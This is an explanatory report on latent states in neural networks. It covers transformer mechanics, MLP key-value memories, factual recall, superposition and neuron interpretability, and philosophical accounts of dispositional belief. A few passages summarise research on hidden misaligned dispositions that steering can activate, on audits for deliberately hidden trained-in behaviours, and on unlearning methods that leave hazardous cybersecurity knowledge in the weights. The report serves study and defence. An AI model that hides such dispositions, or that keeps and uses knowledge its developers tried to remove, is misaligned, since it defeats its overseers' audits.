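# Latent internal states of neural networks and how they become active

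## What is a latent state in a neural network?

A latent state of a neural network is something in the network that carries information and has little or no effect on the current output, but would affect the output under conditions that can arise in normal use. This is a working definition, since the field has not settled on one. For example, a language model writing a recipe has usually learned the capital of Mongolia, but that knowledge doesn't affect the recipe. It would affect the output if the next line of text were a question about the capital.

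A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. The network uses these weights to compute other numbers, called activations, from its input, and it computes new ones each time it runs. Any latent state must be in the weights or the activations.

### The parts of a transformer

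Most language models are transformers, which process text in small units called tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and a stack of layers then revises that vector one layer at a time.

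The vector at a token's position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which is why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes it as a shared memory. At the first layer it holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer it holds the model's prediction of the next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, so a thousand-token prompt produces about 131 million numbers in the residual stream alone, counting it once per layer.

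Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives the result at position $t$ as

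$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value at position $j$ and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight on it. (The name is unlucky. An attention weight is an activation, because the network computes it afresh from the input.) Later positions can read earlier ones and never the reverse. Since the keys and values of all earlier tokens enter the calculation again and again, the software keeps them in an attention cache, also called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them.

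The other part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) has the standard formula:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}} \cdot f(W_{\text{up}}^{\top} x)$$

An MLP uses one weight matrix to expand the residual-stream vector $x$ into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the entries, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

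After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft and colleagues point out that each run has only the weights and the text to work from. The cache adds no other information, because it saves what the model would otherwise recompute from the same text. A plain transformer therefore has nowhere else to carry information from one run to the next, which narrows the search for latent states considerably.

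Reading the numbers in an activation one at a time reveals little, so researchers look for features. A feature is a quantity that someone extracts from an activation. In the simplest case, they choose a direction $v_f$ in the space of possible activations and measure how far the activation $x$ points that way, $v_f \cdot x$. One direction might track whether the text is in French. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features, which are hypotheses about which variables the model uses, from components, which are places in the architecture, such as neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside attention). Karayalçin et al. (2026) note in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that there may be more features than dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be independent of one another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research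 into how networks compute, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede that "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

Researchers test such hypotheses mainly with three tools:

- A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that an experimenter trains to predict some fact from a network's activations.
- Activation patching replaces part of the network's state in one run with its value from another run, to see how the output changes.
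- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run, or subtracts it, to push the output in some direction.

A probe only reads activations, while patching and steering change them and so can show that an activation affects the output. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate patching with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. They copy the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, and the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

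### Four uses of the word "latent"

In statistics, a latent variable is one that analysts infer from other measurements instead of measuring directly. A standard example is general intelligence, which psychologists infer from scores on many tests. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) counts hidden states and the attention cache among a model's latent representations, and by that standard almost everything between input and output is latent. That is too broad for this report, because anyone with access to the model can read every activation exactly, and many activations are affecting the output as it is produced.

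Interpretability researchers also use "latent" as a noun. They train a second, smaller network, most often a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each unit of the dictionary is called "a latent". Sharkey and colleagues explain in a footnote that "feature" already had too many meanings. A latent in this sense need not be dormant, since it can be active and affecting the output. It is also uncertain how well these dictionaries match the model. The same review describes an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 reduced its predictions to the quality expected from a tenth of its training compute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that plain MLP neurons describe the computation as sparsely as these latents do.

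Psychologists call information latent when an animal has picked it up but has no use for it yet. In experiments dating back to 1929, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they ran to where the food or water was. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that language models mostly fail at this kind of learning. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may learn to say whom Plato taught without being able to say who taught Aristotle, although it easily answers the second question when the sentence is in its prompt. The reversed fact is latent in the training text, but on their account the weights generally do not encode it. Information can therefore be latent in the data without being latent in the network.

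In AI safety, "latent" usually refers to a model's hidden disposition to behave differently if something triggers it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) use both this sense and the dictionary sense in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Using a dictionary of roughly 17,000 to 20,000 latents, they compared models before and after further training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Steering the original model along the direction of one latent produced misaligned answers that it did not otherwise give. They conclude that the direction matches a latent capability "present but normally inactive in the base model". That may be so, but the experimenters activated the direction themselves, which leaves open whether any text the original model could read would have the same effect.

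The working definition covers unused information and hidden dispositions. It excludes latent variables in the statistical sense and the units of a learned dictionary, though such a unit may detect a latent state.

A definition that everyone accepts is unlikely, because researchers dispute the more basic notion of a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that any single concept of representation would satisfy even all of them. They distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is one the system can work with, and whether the system in fact uses it. A state can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a rat in a maze may register the texture of the walls, which is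 useless for finding the cheese but becomes useful once the rat looks for a place to climb out. In these terms, a latent state carries information in a format the system can work with, but the system is not currently using it. This description does not fit their account perfectly, because they count a later effect through memory as use and would therefore describe some latent states as already used.

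### A small example

Take one unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Let $q$ stand for a question in the text and $c$ for some cue in the context. The unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\; q + c - 1.5)$$

and the network's output is $4h$. With $q = 1$ and $c = 0$ the sum is $-0.5$, so $h = 0$ and the output is 0. With $q = 1$ and $c = 1$ the sum is $0.5$, so $h = 0.5$ and the output is 2. The unit works as a gate that only the cue can open. In the run without the cue, $h$ gives no hint of what the cue would do. It would be 0 just the same if the output weight were 40 or $-4$ instead of 4, and these would be very different networks. The information is in the weights. This is a **stored disposition**, $c = 1$ is its activating condition, and a person who watched a million runs without the cue would learn nothing about it from $h$ or from the output.

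Now suppose that a value of 0.8, which the network has computed from some earlier word, sits at that word's position. While the model works on the next token, its attention weight on that position is 0, and the value contributes $0 \times 0.8 = 0$. A few tokens later the text returns to the subject, the attention weight becomes 1, and the value contributes 0.8. The value itself is the same throughout. This is a **held activation**. If someone deletes the earlier word and clears the cache, it disappears, whereas the stored disposition survives any change to the text. (Real attention weights do not quite reach 0, because the usual formula gives every position that the model can read some positive share. Hence the "little or no effect" in the definition.)

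Something close to this happens when models recall facts. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) ran four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of prompts that differ in one item, such as the capital of France and the capital of Japan, and copied vectors from one run into the other. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the country's position switched the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while copying the vector at the final position, where the prediction forms, switched it in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed, with 88 to 97% at the final position and 2 to 4% at the country's. The model therefore had the country's identity early on, but that information reached the final position only later, which Agarwal calls "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". The prompts were simple fill-in-the-blank sentences, and calling the information latent needs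 a qualification, because the same run uses it a few layers later. It is a held activation relative to an early layer, such as layer 5, but an ordinary intermediate step in the run as a whole.

For the last case, suppose a value $u$ is 0.8 after one word and 0.3 after another, and the only weight between $u$ and the output is 0. A probe can decode $u$ perfectly, but setting $u$ to 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, since $0 \times 1000 = 0$. Because the weight is fixed, no input can make $u$ affect the output, so $u$ doesn't meet the definition.

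If an experimenter changed the weight to 1, $u$ would act, but the change would make it a different network. The phrase "a condition the network can meet in ordinary running" excludes this case. A question that a user might type clearly counts as such a condition, but a string of gibberish that only a search algorithm would ever find is harder to classify.

Outside toy examples, it can be hard to tell a held activation from a value that nothing in the network uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. In these trials, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper interprets this as support for the view that the information was "present but not used". The probe's success does not show whether the model could have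 used the information under other conditions.

### Mere storage and arbitrary relabelling

The definition has to rule out two mistakes. One is counting mere storage as a latent state. On the loosest view that Baker and colleagues describe, any state that reliably depends on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. The value $u$ represents the earlier word only in this sense. They also give the example of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it. Similarly, stored information counts as a latent state only if the network's own weights can decode it. It is not enough that a researcher can extract it with a well-trained probe.

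The other confusion is arbitrary relabelling. In the run with $q = 1$ and $c = 0$, the sum inside the unit was $-0.5$. An observer could call that number a suppressed urge to answer 2. The label fits the arithmetic but predicts nothing beyond the sum being below zero. Any intermediate number in any calculation can be labelled this way, and an observer with enough freedom in translating numbers into labels can find almost any variable in almost any network. The definition offers some protection because it requires a condition and an effect that do not depend on the label. In the example, these are $c = 1$ and a change in the output from 0 to 2, and anyone can check both without knowing the label.

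## How can weights hold information that no activation shows?

MLP neurons in real models work like the gate in the small example. Each neuron has a fixed vector that it can add to the residual stream, but on most inputs it multiplies that vector by a number close to zero. On those inputs, the information in the vector is only in the weights.

### From weights to activations

In a plain MLP, neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. If $x$ is the residual-stream vector at the current position, the neuron's activation is

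$$a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. The product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well $x$ matches the input weights. The function $f$ is often $\max(0, z)$, which turns every negative match into exactly 0. (Many models add a constant before applying $f$. This sets the threshold, as $-1.5$ did in the example.)

If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, $v_i$ does too, and an activation of 0 shows none of them. Even when the neuron fires, its activation is a single number that measures the match. The content of $v_i$ appears only in the residual stream, mixed with what many other neurons add.

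Llama and Qwen models, among others, use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which has two vectors of input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write its activation as

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, known as SiLU. It is nearly equal to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly 0 when $z$ is large and negative. Some made-up values show the effect:

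| $g$ | $u$ | $\sigma(g)$ | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.78 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.78 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.93 | 0.39 |

The first two rows have the same $u$, but the closed gate makes the activation about 55 times smaller. The last row shows that an open gate isn't enough. The neuron fires strongly only when an input matches both vectors, which most inputs don't. But unlike a plain neuron's, its activation is almost never exactly 0, so the neuron nearly always adds at least a little of its output vector.

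A gated neuron can also add either $v_i$ or $-v_i$, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one per sign. They show that at high activations each sign responds to a single direction in the input, which is the sum of the two input vectors for positive activations and their difference for negative ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

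In a mixture-of-experts model, some weights produce no activations on a given token. Such a model divides its MLP layers into blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to run for each token. The other experts don't run, so the activations for that token contain no information about what their weights encode.

### The key-value account

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP layer as a memory in which $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ is the value stored under it. These keys and values are weights, unlike those in attention, which are activations. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and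 3.6 on average. The sentence beginnings for lower-layer keys often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes", while those for upper-layer keys tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

The evidence about the values was weaker. If a value encodes what usually follows the key's pattern, the word it promotes most should be the word that came next in the key's top example. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, and in the upper layers it happened for at most about 3.5% of neurons. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but it leaves most values unexplained. This way of reading the values may fail in the lower layers because they encode words differently from the output layer.

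A layer also usually combines many entries instead of looking up just one. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual value. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the layer's 4,096 neurons. The remaining half or more were at exactly 0 and contributed nothing to that run.

### Recalling where the Eiffel Tower is

A language model uses several layers and two kinds of component to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they studied about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly.

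Recall begins at "Tower", the last word of the subject. A position can't read later words, so nothing there indicates whether the text will go on to the tower's location, its height or its architect. The early MLPs add many attributes at once, which the 2023 paper calls enrichment. To measure it, the researchers converted the vector at the subject's last word into a ranked list of vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

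Next, attention carries the relation, "is in", to the final position, and then carries the attribute there from "Tower". The researchers found this order by blocking attention from the final position over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers.

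The attention heads extract the answer from the subject's vector rather than just copying its top word. In that vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Yet for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the final position had the right answer as its top word. For MLP updates, the figure was 31.3%. In the Eiffel Tower example, a head reads a vector that contains many facts about the tower and writes mostly "Paris". Later layers adjust the result, and the unembedding gives "Paris" the highest score.

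Some of these heads store facts in their own weights, so facts are not only in the MLPs. The researchers found a head whose weights alone linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the GPT-2 cases where attention extracted the answer, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J.

Under the working definition, the link between the tower and Paris starts as a stored disposition, and the words "Eiffel Tower" are its activating condition. Once the early MLPs have run, "Paris" is a held activation at "Tower". It becomes an active state when attention moves it to the final position. If the same layers also add the architect's name, that name stays a held activation unless the text turns to the architect.

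Reading vectors as lists of words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and using only prompts that the models answered correctly leaves out facts that a model encodes but fails to recall. The location of a fact is also less definite than this account suggests, because researchers can edit a fact by changing weights outside the location that tracing methods identify, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

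Newer work suggests that models recall facts by more than one route. Arora and colleagues found individual neurons that map a city to its US state. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons during fact recall and found that models use several paths to the same answer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If these findings hold, a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

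### The case for superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on apparently unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If each neuron had one clear meaning, a researcher could list a model's stored dispositions by reading its weights, without waiting for the conditions that activate them. Because many neurons don't, most interpretability researchers thought for several years that reading weights this way was hopeless.

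The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The geometry makes this plausible. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but vastly more can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If $n$ other concepts of equal strength are active at the same time, they disturb the reading of any one concept by about

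$$\sqrt{n/4096}$$

With 50 other concepts active, the disturbance is 0.11 against a signal of 1, so the concept is easy to read. With 4,000 active, the disturbance is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well as long as only a few concepts occur together. This is true of most text; for example, a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves the rules of cricket.

Small networks can be forced into something like this by training them to store more features than they have neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, describes a network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with only 30 neurons. The post also illustrates the drawback with an example in which two neurons hold five concepts. If "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network may treat the combination as "apple".

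*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. It assumes a world of many distinct concepts, few of which are present at once. If a network has too few neurons, the best code spreads concepts across them so that a suitable decoder can still recover each one. If it has enough neurons, and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each concept its own neuron. The dispute then depends partly on whether language models have too few neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and nobody knows how many concepts it needs to represent.

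Early measurements supported superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The best current evidence on this side may be a test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are otherwise fairly favourable to neurons. They used 1,500 two-word phrases to compare neurons with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of features. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example, compared with close to 0% for neurons. A probe reading the neurons still detected the phrases with a score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The neurons thus carried information about the phrases, but almost no phrase had a neuron of its own. In a mixture-of-experts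 model, which has many more neurons, the neuron match rate rose to 20.1%, as expected if a shortage of neurons were part of the cause.

Training also makes a difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that can use only a few neurons at a time. A language model described 100 of that model's neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, a 43% improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss (a measure of prediction error). This implies about 61% accuracy for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

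### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups nevertheless went back to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion stated in its title. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata claimed that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

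Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons for later use, but nothing downstream uses that combination. Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions also turn out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay is informal and its audits are preliminary. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how far one counts weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

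In Goodfire's more careful technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so on average the small activations that leak through closed gates contribute little to its predictions.

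They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- They switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
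- They wrote new text from the descriptions, and it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most relevant to stored dispositions because it involves predicting how a neuron will respond to text the researchers had not observed. The descriptions worked best where the neurons fired most strongly, and the paper accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

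The sparsity result came from one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models to find how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the reply, Goodfire also left untouched a "shared expert" that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model needs 12% of its active neurons, or about 18% under Goodfire's own selection rule. Most neurons are still dispensable on any one token, but these figures give less support to the idea that a person could follow what the remaining ones are doing.

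Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds when it fires as well as what makes it fire. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Many neurons may still have unrelated triggers. The "John" neuron has two, and an automated description of them doesn't mention "John", but the neuron makes the same contribution in both cases. Earlier researchers who judged neurons by their triggers alone would have concluded that it represented a mix of unrelated concepts.

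Transcoders, the dictionaries that were supposed to replace neurons, provide independent support. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the features closely match individual neurons. Such features account for around half of all feature activations in late layers, and considerably more in some models, but they are much rarer in early layers. They are also the features that recur most reliably when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start.

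Strong activations of neurons in middle and late layers now look fairly readable, which is a change from 2023. The evidence is much weaker for early layers, weak activations and very specific concepts, such as a two-word phrase. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons strongly tied to one concept respond to others, though different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes. Small groups of neurons may be a better unit of analysis than single neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, features built from neurons that fire together steered models better than features from sparse autoencoders did.

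Stored dispositions should therefore be easier to find by reading the weights when they run through a few strongly firing neurons than when they depend on thousands of weak contributions. In an early practical test by Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026), comparing each neuron of a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the experimenters had trained in and hidden. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

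## Is stored information a state, or only the capacity to enter one?

When a model's weights still hold knowledge that its developers tried to remove, this may mean only that the model would produce the knowledge if asked in the right way, not that it is in any special state. Similarly, an unlit match would burn if struck, but it contains no fire. If stored dispositions are like this, "latent state" is a misleading name for them, because only a capacity exists before the question arrives.

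Philosophers draw a similar distinction among a person's beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. When she is thinking about something else, it is dispositional, or standing. Most beliefs are dispositional most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adults believe a vast number of things, and only a few can be at the front of the mind at once.

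Some cases are harder to classify. Most people would agree at once that 8,417 is larger than 6, although they have probably never considered it. They may have believed it all along, or only been able to work it out. The same doubt arises for networks, which also answer questions that never came up in training.

### Beliefs in the weights and beliefs in the activations

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) suggest in a footnote to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model's weights store dispositional representations and its activations carry occurrent ones. They are responding to the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights seem to fail this condition because they stay fixed after training. But activations depend on the prompt, and a model often answers better after a few examples or a correction.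 Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a model could have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. Its weights would still guide what it does, but they would not be beliefs because they would not respond to evidence.

This proposal matches the terms used here fairly well, with stored dispositions corresponding to dispositional representations and active states to occurrent ones. Held activations are harder to place, because information can be in the activations without being occurrent. If a model computes the name of the Eiffel Tower's architect at the word "Tower" and never uses it, the name is in the activations, but it is hardly "before the mind" in the way that Eve's belief is when she watches the sparrow.

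A system built around a language model can also keep dispositional beliefs outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses simulated characters whose software writes their observations to a text file and later feeds the relevant ones back to the model. The paper argues that the best candidate for such a character's belief is a sentence in the file.

Whether stored information must be a separate internal state to count as a belief depends on what a belief is. For dispositionalists, to have a belief is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways, so a capacity of the right kind is already a belief. Representationalists also require an internal state that has the belief's content and plays the right causal role, so for them it matters whether a network has a separate state for each thing it has stored. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote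 an estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists of some kind.

### Can a fact have its own state if all the weights are shared?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some networks have no states that fit the everyday idea of a belief. People ordinarily assume that beliefs are functionally discrete, have a meaning, and cause behaviour. They call this assumption propositional modularity. Discreteness implies that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. If a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and all the weights contribute to every answer, it is hard to see which part of it could be the belief that dogs have fur.

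A very small network shows how far this argument goes. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results to get its answer. Question A has the inputs $(1, 1)$ and question B has $(1, -1)$, so with the weights at $(1, 1)$ the answers are 2 and 0. To change the answer to B from 0 to 4 without changing the answer to A, an experimenter must set the weights to $(3, -1)$. Both weights change although only one answer does, so neither weight is the stored answer to B.

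The two answers can still be changed separately. The edit added $(2, -2)$ to the weights, which is twice B's input pattern, and this contributes $2 - 2 = 0$ to the answer to A. Each answer corresponds to its own direction in the space of possible weights rather than to a single weight. But the edit also changes the answer to a third question, C, whose input pattern is $(1, 0)$, from 1 to 3. With only two weights, no edit can change the answer to B without also changing the answer to A or C.

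Distributed storage is therefore compatible with discrete items as long as their input patterns barely overlap. A large model has far more room for nearly perpendicular patterns than this network does, but it also stores far more. Researchers have to measure how discrete its facts are, and the answer can differ from one fact to the next. In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich described the original argument as applying to "certain sorts of connectionist models", and the paper predates transformers by decades.

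### The common-cause criterion

Another reply is to examine how the network produces its answers instead of searching for a weight or direction that contains the fact. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed this approach in 1990 as an account of tacit knowledge, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

Davies placed tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written in its code or database, where the program can look it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever is going on inside. In Budding's example, a network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. The philosopher W. V. Quine had objected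 to talk of tacit rules by asking what makes one set of rules the set that guides a speaker's behaviour if many sets fit it.

For Davies, tacit knowledge requires "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" across a group of related inputs and outputs, such as all the ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is and the answers to them. If a separate mechanism produces "Paris" for each phrasing, the system doesn't have tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris, even if it never makes a mistake.

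An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by changing something inside the system. Imagine a lookup table with one row for each sentence, and a network in which every question about the tower passes through one mechanism. Both start out giving the right answers. The experimenter then edits one row of the table, and the mechanism in the network, to say "Rome":

| Prompt | Lookup table after the edit | Network after the edit |
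|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to | Paris | Rome |
| The city with the Eiffel Tower is | Paris | Rome |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin |

Each row of the lookup table carries information and would affect the output if its sentence came up, so each is a stored disposition under the working definition. But no single item in the table explains the whole group of answers. A better-designed table could have such an item. If it had one row per landmark, and a program that found the landmark's name in any sentence, editing the tower's row would change all three answers. A lookup table can therefore meet the criterion, which concerns how many different responses depend on the same entry.

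Training can turn a network that stores answers into one that computes them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on both, because it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there. It then lost the memorised answers. It answered the training sums correctly before and after the change, but the answers had different causes. By Davies's criterion it ended up with tacit knowledge of addition, and each answer became something it could work out, like the fact that 8,417 is larger than 6. Such a network stores the procedure as a state but has only the capacity to produce the answer to a particular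 sum.

Storing information isn't enough for a latent state, because the system must also be able to decode what it stores, and a dictionary can't. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that people can learn about words from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A language model does decode its own contents, but they don't think this is enough for belief, which they say must also have truth as its standard of correctness. A state that only helps to predict text does its job even when it is false, so they doubt that a model trained only on ordinary text has beliefs, although further training for truthfulness might change that. A latent state doesn't need to have truth as its standard.

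### Do language models meet the criterion?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge, because he required inputs with a shared meaning to share a physical property that sends them all to the same mechanism. In a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no such property. Budding proposes a weaker requirement for language models: inputs with similar meanings must produce nearby vectors.

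The weaker requirement may be unnecessary for inputs that share a word. Before the first layer, a transformer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, apart from a position term in some models. All questions that contain "Eiffel Tower" therefore start with a common property in Davies's strict sense, and context introduces differences only later. The weaker requirement is still necessary for paraphrases that never name the tower.

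The main evidence for a common cause comes from editing facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) changed the weights of one MLP layer so that a model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each edit was based on a single sentence and its new answer, but the answer usually carried over to paraphrases, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed other facts as well. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits in other layers worked about equally well, so the fact's location remains uncertain. In addition, a strong new entry could override several separate sources of the old answer, which would look just like editing a single common cause. These experiments show that many phrasings pass through a place where one change affects them all, but it is less certain that the original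 fact had one cause.

### Facts that a model encodes but can't recall

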